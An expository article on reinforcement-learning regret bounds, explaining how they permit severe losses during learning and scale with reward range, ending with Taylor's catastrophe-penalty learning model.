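# Why regret bounds in reinforcement learning allow severe losses during learning, and how they depend on the reward range

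## What regret is and what a regret bound promises

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions in an unknown environment by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward after each action. Regret, a standard measure of how well a learner does this, is the total reward the learner forgoes because it did not know the environment from the start. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on regret.

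The simplest version of the problem goes back to 1933, when William R. Thompson asked how a medical trial could shift patients towards the better drug while the evidence was still coming in. The textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, illustrates the difficulty with a two-lever slot machine. After five pulls of each lever, the left has paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, an average of 4, and the right has paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 2. With ten pulls to go, the player may neglect the better lever by staying on the left or may waste pulls by continuing to test the right. Someone who knew the payout odds would pull the better lever every time, and regret is the difference between that person's winnings and the player's.

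### The setting

At each step, the learner takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward from the environment. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and network messages, and whose observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

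An *environment* is the rule that determines the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. For the player at the slot machine, it is the hidden payout odds of the two levers. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action based on what has happened so far, such as "pull the lever with the higher average to date". A learner is a policy that has to work without knowing which environment it is in.

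In a *bandit*, an action affects the present reward but not later situations. For example, a shop that tests two positions for its "buy it now" button faces a bandit if the page one visitor sees has no effect on the next visitor. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has states, and the current state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A bandit is an MDP with one state. Leike notes that most Atari video games are MDPs if the last four frames are treated as a single observation. In an MDP with several states, a bad action can reduce later rewards as well as the present one, because it can put the learner in a worse state.

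### The definition

Let $T$ be the *horizon*, the number of steps over which reward counts. The regret of a learner $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the average over possible outcomes when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The second term is the learner's expected total reward. The first term is the same quantity for the comparison policy $\pi'$ that does best in $\mu$. That policy can be chosen with full knowledge of $\mu$, so it doesn't need to explore. Both policies start from the same place.

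The comparison is with the best policy for the true environment, and not with a life free of losses. Suppose that one treatment works for 30% of patients and another for 20%, and that a doctor who does not know this treats 10,000 patients in turn. Always giving the better treatment yields 3,000 successes on average. A learner that gives the worse one to 2,000 of the patients gets 2,800, so its regret is 200. Treatment has failed for 7,200 patients, but 7,000 of those failures would have happened under the best policy too, and regret leaves them out. (In a bandit with fixed odds like this one, regret is always the gap between the actions, here 0.1, times the expected number of times that the learner picks the worse action.)

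In the formula above, the comparison policy starts from the same place as the learner did, so damage that the learner cannot repair adds to its regret on every remaining step. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a good part of the literature uses a different comparison. It divides time into episodes and compares the learner in each episode with a policy that behaved exactly as the learner did in all earlier episodes and acts optimally from then on. This policy inherits any irreparable damage from earlier episodes, so the damage does not count as regret in later ones. A learner can therefore ruin its prospects in the first episode and still have low regret under this definition.

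The best policy is sometimes too demanding a standard. If nothing constrains how rewards arise, they might alternate, with the left lever paying 1 on odd steps and the right lever paying 1 on even steps. A perfectly informed player would collect 10,000 units in 10,000 steps, while a player who stays on either lever would collect 5,000. Without some assumption about the pattern, no learner can be sure of coming near 10,000, so for such *adversarial* bandits researchers usually compare the learner only with policies that repeat one action throughout. When each action has fixed odds, this restriction doesn't change the standard, because the best policy is to repeat the best action.

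### From regret to a bound

For any single environment, zero regret is easy. Some policy is best there, and a learner that happens to follow it loses nothing. A regret bound is interesting because of the order in which it makes its choices. One learner comes first, then any environment from a stated class $\mathcal{M}$, and the same learner must do well in whichever one it meets:

$$\text{there is a } \pi \text{ such that, for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}, \quad R_T(\pi,\mu) \le B(T).$$

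The class $\mathcal{M}$ specifies what the learner can assume about the environment. If the class is large, the learner can assume little, and for some classes no useful $B$ exists. If the true environment is outside $\mathcal{M}$, the bound does not apply.

The weakest bound that people usually care about is a *sublinear* one, meaning that the average regret per step, $R_T/T$, tends to zero as $T$ grows, although total regret may keep rising forever. For example, a regret of $3\sqrt{T}$ is 300 units after 10,000 steps and 3,000 units after a million, so the average falls from 0.03 to 0.003 units per step. Leike calls a class of environments *learnable* if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it.

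How fast regret grows also depends on whether the odds or the horizon $T$ is fixed first. For bandits with fixed odds, some learners have regret that grows only like $\ln T$, yet there is also a proof that no learner can beat $\sqrt{T}$. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* why both results are correct. The logarithmic result fixes the odds and then lets $T$ go to infinity, so any gap between the levers eventually becomes obvious. The $\sqrt{T}$ result fixes $T$ and then takes the worst odds for that horizon. With $T=10{,}000$, two levers whose chances of paying differ by 0.01 are close to the worst case, because the gap is too small to detect reliably in that many pulls, yet always choosing the wrong lever gives a regret of 100.

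Many papers have no fixed horizon and use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead, so that a reward $n$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^n$ as much as a reward now. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average:

$$U \;=\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n} r_n .$$

Regret is again the best achievable expected value of $U$ minus the learner's. With rewards in $[0,1]$, it also lies in $[0,1]$, so it corresponds to $R_T/T$ rather than to $R_T$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon, so a discount factor of 0.9999 corresponds to roughly 10,000 steps. The counterpart of sublinear regret is average regret that tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1 in every environment of the class, with a possibly different learner for each $\gamma$. The two versions are closely related but not interchangeable. Leike observes that a policy that is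 optimal for discounted reward can have linear undiscounted regret if it gives up reward in the distant future for earlier reward in an environment that does not allow recovery.

A weaker kind of guarantee bounds *Bayesian* regret, which is the average regret under a prior that assigns each environment a probability. It is weaker than a bound for every environment because a disaster in an improbable environment barely changes the average. With finitely many environments, it still limits the regret in each of them. Kosoy's main theorem bounds the average over $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Regret is never negative, so the regret under any one hypothesis is at most the sum over all of them, which is $N$ times the average. The theorem therefore also gives a worst-case bound, larger by a further factor of $N$.

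### A standard guarantee: Exp3

Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"), which Auer and colleagues introduced for adversarial bandits, is a good example because its guarantee needs so few assumptions. There are $K$ actions, and every reward lies in $[0,1]$. The rewards may otherwise follow any sequence that does not depend on the learner's actions.

Exp3 keeps a weight for each action, initially 1. On each step it does the following:

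1. It gives action $i$ the probability $p_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,w_i/W + \varepsilon/K$, where $w_i$ is the weight of the action, $W$ is the sum of all the weights and $\varepsilon$ is a small exploration rate.
2. It draws an action at random with these probabilities and receives the reward $x$.
3. It estimates the reward of the chosen action as $\hat{x} = x/p_i$ and that of every other action as 0.
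4. It multiplies the weight of the chosen action by $\exp(\varepsilon \hat{x}/K)$.

Dividing by $p_i$ makes the estimates right on average. An action with reward $x$ gets the estimate $x/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so the estimate's mean is $x$. The $\varepsilon/K$ term ensures that every action always has some chance of being chosen. Without it, the learner might abandon an action that gives low rewards early on and miss the large rewards it gives later.

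The proof tracks $W$. The total weight can grow only through rewards that the learner actually collects, which puts a ceiling on it. At the same time $W$ is at least the weight of the best single action, which grows with that action's estimated reward, and this puts a floor under it. Comparing the logarithms of the two and taking expectations gives

$$G_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[G] \;\le\; (e-1)\,\varepsilon\, G_{\max} + \frac{K\ln K}{\varepsilon},$$

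where $G$ is the learner's total reward and $G_{\max}$ is that of the best single action. The ceiling relies on $\varepsilon\hat{x}/K$ never exceeding 1, which holds because no reward exceeds 1. So the reward range enters the argument at an early stage, and a wider range means a proportionally larger bound.

The first term on the right grows with $\varepsilon$ and the second shrinks. Since $G_{\max}$ is at most $T$, a learner that knows $T$ can set $\varepsilon = \sqrt{K\ln K/((e-1)T)}$ (or 1, if that is smaller), which makes the two terms equal when $G_{\max}=T$. The result is

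$$G_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[G] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{TK\ln K}.$$

With $K=2$ and $T=10{,}000$, the exploration rate is about 0.009, each of the two terms is at most about 154, and the bound is about 309 units. No learner could lose more than 10,000 units here, so Exp3's average loss per step relative to the better action is at most about 3% of the maximum, whatever the rewards are. The bound caps the total loss over the 10,000 steps but doesn't specify when the losses occur.

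Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) give a bound with a smaller constant in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. They bound the regret of a version of Exp3 by $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, which is about 167 units in the same case, and by $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, about 235, when the learner does not know the horizon. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) keeps the second constant while reducing the computation per step. Strictly, these figures are for *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner with the action that is best on average rather than best in hindsight. Auer and Chiang (2016) explain in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* that the distinction disappears if the rewards are fixed before play begins, but can matter if an adversary chooses them in response to the learner's actions.

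Auer and colleagues also prove that for any learner, some choice of rewards forces an expected regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$ (for $T \ge K$), so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. In the example this lower bound is only 7 units, so the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, but both bounds grow with $\sqrt{T}$.

All of this concerns *expected* regret, an average over the learner's own random draws. A single run can have much higher regret. When $p_i$ is small, the estimate $x/p_i$ is occasionally enormous, and Auer and colleagues calculate that these swings can raise the regret of one Exp3 run to the order of $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for $T=10{,}000$, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. A *high-probability* bound limits the regret of the run itself, except with some small probability $\delta$. To get one,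 they had to change the algorithm. Their variant, Exp3.P, adds a bonus to each action's estimate, which is larger for actions that have usually had a low probability of being chosen. Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. This bound grows with $T$ nearly as slowly as the bound on expected regret, but its constants are larger. For two actions, 10,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, their theorem guarantees a regret below about 2,880 units, more than nine times Exp3's bound on expected regret.

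## What a regret bound allows while the learner is still learning

A regret bound limits the learner's total loss but not how that loss is distributed across steps. With two actions, 10,000 steps and rewards in $[0,1]$, Exp3's bound allows up to 309 units of expected loss relative to the better action.

### Three ways to spend 309 units

The following learners all stay within the budget:

- One loses 0.03 on every step, which makes 300 units. This happens if the two levers' chances of paying differ by 0.03 and the learner never leaves the worse one.
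- Another loses the full 1 on each of the first 309 steps and nothing afterwards. Here one lever always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the learner starts with a long run on the wrong lever.
- A third faces the same two levers and pulls the worthless one on every 33rd step until the end, losing 303 units.

The difference between these two cases may matter little to a shop testing button positions, but it matters to a doctor. In the first case, every patient has a slightly lower chance of recovery, while in the second, 309 patients in a row get a treatment that never works.

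Exp3 itself produces scattered losses. Its exploration term $\varepsilon/K$ is about 0.0045 in this example, so Exp3 pulls a worthless lever at least 45 times on average, and the minimum chance of such a pull is the same on the last step as on the first. Neu (2015) notes in *Explore no more* that one common way to get high-probability guarantees is to force the learner to choose uniformly at random on at least the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps.

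The bound excludes an expected total loss above 309. In a bandit with fixed odds, where no step has a negative expected loss, the learner can therefore expect a full loss on at most 309 steps and a loss of one half or more on at most 618. It can't lose 0.1 on every step, because that would total 1,000. But on any particular step, the bound still allows a loss as large as the reward range, which is 1. A longer horizon doesn't change this. Over a million steps the bound is about 3,090, so the share of steps on which the learner can take a full loss falls from 3% to 0.3%, while the number of such steps rises tenfold.

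### Why the budget cannot be cut to nothing

No algorithm achieves a regret bound below one unit, except over short horizons. Such a bound would rule out a full-range loss that is certain to occur.

The reason is that small differences between levers take a long time to detect. Suppose one lever gives a reward with probability $1/2$ and the other with probability $1/2+\Delta$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. After $n$ pulls of a lever, the observed average is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls to detect the gap. If $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, that is about $T$ pulls, the length of the whole run. The learner can then do little better than guess, and a wrong guess loses $\Delta T$, or about $\sqrt{T}$, in expected reward. With $K$ levers, at least one gets no more than $T/K$ pulls, so gaps of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ are hard to detect,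 which leads to a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this intuition into a short proof. For two levers it goes as follows:

1. Let one lever pay with probability $1/4$ and the other with probability $1/4+\Delta$. Imagine first a learner whose feedback contains no trace of the gap, because both levers appear to pay with probability $1/4$. Averaged over which lever is better, it chooses correctly half the time and loses $\Delta T/2$.
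2. Real feedback differs only slightly from this uninformative feedback. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two sources of data apart, is at most $2T\Delta^2$ over the whole run.
3. Pinsker's inequality converts that divergence into a limit on behaviour. Real feedback can raise the share of pulls that go to the better lever by at most $\Delta\sqrt{T}$.
4. The real learner's regret is therefore at least $\Delta T\,(1/2-\Delta\sqrt{T})$. With $\Delta = 1/(4\sqrt{T})$, this equals $\sqrt{T}/16$.

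This is an average over the two possible arrangements of the levers, so the learner's regret is at least this large in at least one of them. For 10,000 steps, the gap is 0.0025 and the unavoidable regret is 6.25 units.

The lower bound by Auer and colleagues has a slightly different constant. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) gives it as $\tfrac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}$, which also covers horizons shorter than the number of actions. For longer horizons, the bound exceeds 1 once $KT$ exceeds 400, or after 200 steps with two actions. Beyond that point, no learner can guarantee an expected regret below one full-range loss.

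This result shows that no learner can have a regret guarantee small enough to rule out a severe loss. It doesn't show that a severe loss must occur, because the hard environments in the proof contain no severe mistakes. The 6.25 units of regret come from 2,500 wrong pulls that each lose 0.0025 on average.

A cruder argument does establish a severe loss, but only one. If one lever always pays 1, the other always pays 0 and nothing marks them beforehand, then in one of the two arrangements the learner has at least an even chance of taking a full loss on its first pull. After that pull it knows which lever pays and need never repeat the mistake. Large losses that occur every time are quick to learn about, so rare ones are more troublesome.

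### A rare disaster

Suppose that an action usually works but causes a disaster costing $L$ with probability $p$ on each try. Until the first disaster, its record looks exactly like that of a harmless action. A learner with only its own experience to go on needs $1/p$ tries on average to see one, and each try has an expected cost of $pL$. By the time the learner has seen a disaster, it has therefore paid

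$$\frac{1}{p}\times pL \;=\; L$$

in expectation, however small $p$ is. Halving $p$ doubles the wait and leaves the price the same.

The learner could stop taking the action earlier, but it would have little evidence for doing so. If $p$ is one in a thousand, a hundred tries will pass without a disaster about 90% of the time. A learner that gives up the action on so little evidence will also give it up in environments where it is harmless and useful. Even one disaster shows only that disasters happen, and is little evidence of how often. After $m$ disasters, an estimate of $p$ is typically off by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it takes around a hundred disasters to know $p$ to within 10%.

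Regret also lets gains offset disasters. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.990, while a risky one gives 0.995 except on one try in a hundred, when a disaster reduces the reward to 0. The risky action's average reward is about 0.985, so each use adds about 0.005 to regret. A learner that takes it on all 10,000 steps has about 100 disasters and a regret of about 50 units, a sixth of the 309 units the bound allows. If the safe action gave 0.980 instead, the risky action would have the higher average. The comparison policy would then have about 100 disasters too, and a learner that avoided them by taking the safe action would incur regret.

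Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argue that most of the theory can take this attitude only because it assumes that any early mistake can be made up for later. In bandits, the assumption is that rewards are bounded, which limits the expected loss from trying any action once. They prove that without a lower bound on rewards, a single exploratory step can have infinite expected regret. In their construction, the learner sees how unfamiliar the current situation is and then either acts or does nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, while the reward for acting falls as the situation becomes more unfamiliar. If the average unfamiliarity is infinite, a learner that acts on the first step however unfamiliar the situation is incurs an infinite expected loss on that step. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, regardless of unfamiliarity.

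### What the average hides

The 309 units also limit only the average regret over possible runs. For example, a learner might find the better of two levers immediately in 97% of runs, with zero regret, and stay on a worthless lever for all 10,000 steps in the other 3%, losing 10,000 units. Its expected regret is 300, which is within the bound. If regret cannot be negative, the bound on its expected value implies only Markov's inequality for a single run, which says that the chance of losing $x$ units or more is at most $309/x$. For a loss of at least 5,000 units, that limit is about 6%.

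One might think that real algorithms are much better than this crude limit, and that it matters only for artificial examples. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that for an important group of algorithms it is nearly exact. They call an algorithm *optimized* if its expected regret grows like $\ln T$ with the smallest possible constant. Examples are Thompson sampling, which descends from the 1933 proposal, and KL-UCB, which always takes the action with the highest mean that the data still make plausible. Let $N_2(T)$ be the number of times that such an algorithm takes the second-best action. Under a condition on the rewards discussed below, their theorem gives

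$$\frac{\ln \mathbb{P}\big(N_2(T)>x\big)}{\ln x}\;\longrightarrow\;-1 \qquad\text{as } T\to\infty,$$

uniformly for $x$ between $T^{a}$ and $(1-a)T$, for any $a$ between 0 and 1. Put loosely, the chance of a regret above $x$ is about $1/x$. The statement is on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Markov's inequality already limits the chance of a regret proportional to $T$ to the order of $\ln T/T$, and the theorem shows that optimized algorithms come about as close to this limit as they can.

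Regret can be far larger than in a typical run. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) rewards with variance 1 and two actions whose mean rewards differ by 1, Fan and Glynn cite a limit theorem under which regret after 10,000 steps is normally around 18, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the whole distribution of regret followed a bell curve, a regret of 1,000 would be more than a hundred standard deviations from the mean and would almost never happen. Its actual probability is on the order of one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

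These bad runs have a specific cause, which is bad luck with the best action near the start. The algorithm concludes that the action is poor and then seldom tries it again, so the mistake can last for most of the run. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the means of the best and second-best actions, and let $d(m,\mu)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence per pull between rewards with mean $m$ and rewards with mean $\mu$. If the best action's rewards look as though their mean were some $m$ below $\mu_2$, an optimized algorithm gives that action only about $\ln T/d(m,\mu_2)$ pulls in the whole run. The probability that the best action produces such misleading rewards for that many pulls is roughly

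$$\exp\!\left(-d(m,\mu_1)\,\frac{\ln T}{d(m,\mu_2)}\right)=T^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)} .$$

It takes only about $\ln T$ unlucky rewards from the better action to produce regret proportional to $T$. Overrating the worse action is much less likely to last, because the algorithm keeps pulling that action and would need roughly $T$ lucky rewards to keep overrating it. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret, the worse action's observed average is close to its true mean.

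The exponent in this formula explains the condition in the theorem. For Gaussian rewards, the ratio is $(\mu_1-m)^2/(\mu_2-m)^2$, which approaches 1 as $m$ becomes very low, and this gives the $1/x$ tail. Fan and Glynn call reward families with this property *discrimination equivalent*. Rewards that are either 0 or 1 do not have it, because $m$ can't go below 0. For these rewards, the exponent for KL-UCB is $\ln(1-\mu_1)/\ln(1-\mu_2)$. If two treatments work for 30% and 20% of patients, the exponent is about 1.6, so large regret is rarer than $1/x$, though its probability still falls only as a power of $x$. If they work for 30% and 29%, the exponent is 1.04. In every family they study, the tail gets arbitrarily close to $1/x$ as the best two actions become more alike, although each wrong choice then loses less reward.

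Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend this beyond Fan and Glynn's one-parameter families in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They show that the class of all reward distributions on $[0,1]$ is not discrimination equivalent, so the exact $1/x$ law need not hold for algorithms tuned to that class. They also prove that the regret tail of a generalized version of KL-UCB is no heavier than about $1/x$. If the rewards can take only finitely many known values, they find the exact exponent. For arbitrary rewards on $[0,1]$, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

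All of this assumes that the algorithm has the right model of the rewards. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB assumes Gaussian rewards and the true variance is twice what it assumes, the chance of a regret above $x$ falls only like $1/\sqrt{x}$. Expected regret then grows at least nearly as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, instead of like $\ln T$. Streaks in the rewards have a similar effect. With 0-or-1 rewards and means of 0.8 and 0.7, the chance falls like $1/x^{1.34}$ if successive rewards are independent. If the better lever instead pays 87.5% of the time after a win and 50% after a loss, its long-run average is still 0.8, but the chance falls only like $1/x^{0.58}$.

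### Lighter tails, at a price

More exploration makes large regret rarer. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB explores $1+b$ times as much, the chance of a regret above $x$ falls at least as fast as about $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling the exploration therefore turns a $1/x$ tail into a $1/x^2$ tail. The learner takes worse actions more often in ordinary runs, but it is less likely to get stuck on one in an unlucky run.

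Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that if an algorithm has logarithmic expected regret in every fixed environment, its chance of regret proportional to $T$ shrinks only like a power of $1/T$. They make such large regret far less likely with an algorithm that gives up logarithmic regret and settles for a worst-case expected regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. Its probability of regret above $x$ is at most about $\exp(-c\,x/\sqrt{KT})$ for some constant $c$. This protection comes partly from exploring more at the beginning and less towards the end than standard methods do, which means accepting more losses early on.

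In a follow-up, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) work out the whole trade-off. If an algorithm knows the horizon $T$ and is allowed expected regret of order $T^{\beta}$ in a fixed environment, the lowest achievable probability of a much larger regret is about $\exp(-T^{\beta})$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. At $\beta=0$, which corresponds to logarithmic expected regret, this probability no longer falls exponentially. They compare the usual practice of minimizing expected regret alone to choosing an investment portfolio by its expected return and ignoring its risk.

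A $\sqrt{T}$ bound on expected regret doesn't guarantee that regret has a light tail. In *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) show that the variance of regret is typically of order $T^2$ for a family of algorithms that includes a version of Exp3 without forced exploration. This is the largest possible order when losses are bounded. The regret of a single run can therefore differ from the average by an amount proportional to $T$, with a probability that does not vanish as $T$ grows. The average can still stay near $\sqrt{T}$ because, in an adversarial bandit, some runs beat the best single action and offset the very bad ones.

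### What a high-probability bound adds

A high-probability bound partly addresses this problem. When the permitted failure probability $\delta$ is 0.01, a run of Exp3.P has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit of about 2,880 units.

How much this says about the exceptional runs depends on when one chooses $\delta$. In the usual results for UCB, the family of algorithms to which KL-UCB belongs, Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that $\delta$ is an input. Someone who sets it to 0.01 gets a guarantee for 99% of runs and none for the rest, which might lose everything. Some algorithms satisfy such a bound for every $\delta$ at once. One is Exp3-IX, from *Explore no more*, whose regret exceeds the order of

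$$\sqrt{KT}\;\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\sqrt{\ln K}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$, whatever $\delta$ is. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, making the exception ten times rarer raises the limit by a fixed number of units. This is a much stronger guarantee, since it covers the exceptional runs too and implies that the worst of them are exponentially rare.

The high-probability bound still limits only the total regret in a run. A run with a budget of 2,880 units can include 2,880 full-range losses, in any order. The bound on expected regret allows 309 on average, but individual runs can exceed that average.

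In bandits with fixed odds, many results about individual runs count each wrong choice by how much less reward it gives on average than the best action. Fan and Glynn define regret this way. Simchi-Levi and colleagues separate this quantity from random variation in the rewards and show that the variation rarely shifts the total by much more than the order of $\sqrt{T}$. But this doesn't limit the number of disasters. The risky action that gives a reward of 0 on one try in a hundred adds about 0.005 to this kind of regret every time the learner takes it, whether or not a disaster follows. The learner could therefore take that action on all 10,000 steps without exceeding a limit of 309 units, even if that limit held in every run.

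## How the bound grows with the range of rewards

In the last example, a disaster wiped out the reward of a single step. Real disasters can be far worse, so a learner that may face them needs a wider reward range. The regret bound grows in proportion to the width of that range.

### Why regret scales with the width

Take any environment with rewards in $[0,1]$ and replace each reward $r$ by $m+Wr$, so that the new rewards lie in $[m,m+W]$. (From here on, $W$ is the width of the range, not the total weight in Exp3.) Over $T$ steps, a policy now collects

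$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(m+W r_t) \;=\; mT + W\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

The term $mT$ is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract the learner's total from the comparison policy's. The new regret is therefore $W$ times the old regret.

A learner that knows $m$ and $W$ can convert each reward $x$ in $[m,m+W]$ to $(x-m)/W$ and then act as it would for rewards in $[0,1]$. So every learner for $[0,1]$ has a counterpart for $[m,m+W]$ that takes the same actions and has $W$ times the regret. If a learner guarantees regret below $B(T)$ on $[0,1]$, its counterpart guarantees regret below $W\,B(T)$ on $[m,m+W]$. If no learner can guarantee regret below $b(T)$ on $[0,1]$, none can guarantee regret below $W\,b(T)$ on $[m,m+W]$, because the reverse conversion would turn such a learner into one that guarantees regret below $b(T)$ on $[0,1]$. The argument applies to both bandits and MDPs, but in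 MDPs the diameter, a measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another, can also multiply the bound.

The proof works only if every policy collects the same number of rewards. If a run can end early, adding a negative $m$ to each reward favours policies that end it sooner.

Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, argue that a good bound should behave this way, since a temperature forecaster should do equally well in Celsius and Fahrenheit. On this view, the range $[0,1]$ is only a choice of unit. Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, note that virtually all earlier work on reinforcement learning assumes rewards in a fixed range of this kind.

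In these units, 1 is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes of a single step. If the worst outcome is very bad, ordinary gains and losses are tiny in comparison.

### A range with room for a disaster

Suppose there are again two actions and 10,000 steps, and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a disaster gives a reward of −1,000,000. The reward range is now 1,000,001 wide, and Exp3's bound rises from 309 to about 309 million. The bound still allows 309 of the worst possible steps, but each of those is now a disaster that loses far more than the 10,000 that ordinary rewards could add up to over the whole run.

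The same comparison is even clearer when the rewards are rescaled to $[0,1]$. A disaster becomes 0, an ordinary reward of 0 becomes 0.999999, and an ordinary reward of 1 stays at 1. Over 10,000 steps, the best and worst ordinary performance then differ by only 0.01 units, while the bound is still 309. The bound therefore does not constrain ordinary performance. A learner that earned 0 on every step but caused no disasters would have a regret of at most 10,000 in the original units, about 1/30,000 of what the bound permits.

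A better algorithm can't remove the problem, because the lower bound also grows in proportion to the reward range. For this horizon it was about 7 units with rewards in $[0,1]$, so here no learner can guarantee an expected regret below about 7 million.

A longer run does help eventually, but the wait grows with the square of the width. Dividing Exp3's bound by $T$ gives a bound on the average regret per step, and this falls to a target $\eta$ when

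$$T \;=\; 4(e-1)\,K\ln K\left(\frac{W}{\eta}\right)^{2}.$$

For two actions and a target of 0.01, the numbers are:

| Width of the range | Exp3's bound after 10,000 steps | Steps until the average bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 309 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 | 309,000 | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 309 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²² | 9.5 × 10⁴⁴ |

At a million steps per second, the steps in the third row would take about 3,000 years. The number of steps grows with $W^2$ because the number of pulls needed to detect a gap of $\Delta$ rises from about $1/\Delta^2$ to as much as $(W/\Delta)^2$. The same growth applies to any learner's guarantee, not just Exp3's. The scaled lower bound implies that with two actions, no learner can guarantee an average regret of 0.01 in fewer than $50W^2$ steps, which is $5\times10^{13}$ for a width of one million.

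### Taylor's models of learning with catastrophes

The last row of the table uses a penalty of about the size considered in *Online Learning 2*, a post by Ryan Carey on the forum LessWrong dated 29 October 2016. The post describes an idea of the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor's for learning with such penalties. The motivation was that the usual ways of training machine learning systems handle rare catastrophes badly.

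In the model, the learner receives an input $x$ and chooses an action $i$. The action earns a reward $R(x,i)$ between 0 and $b$ and carries a risk of catastrophe $C(x,i)$ between 0 and 1. The payoff is

$$M(x,i) \;=\; R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the *risk tolerance*, which might be around $10^{-20}$. At that value, a full unit of reward justifies a catastrophe risk of one in $10^{20}$ and no more. The payoffs have a range of width $b+1/\tau$.

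Learning happens in two phases. During exploration the learner may choose catastrophic actions, because they take place in a simulation or because human overseers merely assess them. It then commits to one action for deployment, and regret is the amount by which that action's average payoff falls short of the best one. A standard algorithm called Median Elimination finds an action within $\epsilon$ of the best, with probability $1-\delta$, after a number of exploration steps of order

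$$K\left(b+\frac1\tau\right)^{2}\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}} .$$

With $b=1$ and $\tau=10^{-20}$, the squared factor is $10^{40}$. This is the same quadratic cost as in the table.

Taylor's idea is to focus on inputs that are likely to be dangerous. Let $p$ be the distribution of inputs in deployment, and let $q_i$ be the distribution of inputs when action $i$ causes a catastrophe. Suppose the learner could draw inputs from $q_i$ and multiply each observed risk by $p/q_i$ to correct for deliberately choosing dangerous inputs. Every draw would then give the action's average risk, so one draw would be enough to find it.

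In practice the learner has only a guess $\hat q_i$. The model requires the guess to contain a grain of truth, in the sense that $\hat q_i(x)\ge q_i(x)/a$ for every input and some known constant $a$. The learner draws $x$ from $p$ and $x'$ from $\hat q_i$ and works with a capped substitute for the payoff:

$$S_i \;=\; R(x,i)-\min\left\{a(b+\epsilon),\;\frac{p(x')\,C(x',i)}{\hat q_i(x')\,\tau}\right\}.$$

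The width of this range is $b+a(b+\epsilon)$, and $\tau$ no longer appears in it. With $b=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $a=100$, the squared factor in the number of steps drops from $10^{40}$ to about $10^4$.

Capping the penalty is harmless here because it changes the payoffs only of actions too dangerous to be within $\epsilon$ of the best. The model assumes that some action has no risk, so the best capped payoff is at least 0 on average. An action within $\epsilon$ of the best must then have an average capped penalty below $b+\epsilon$, and Carey proves that the cap never takes effect for any such action. Its capped payoff therefore equals its true payoff on average.

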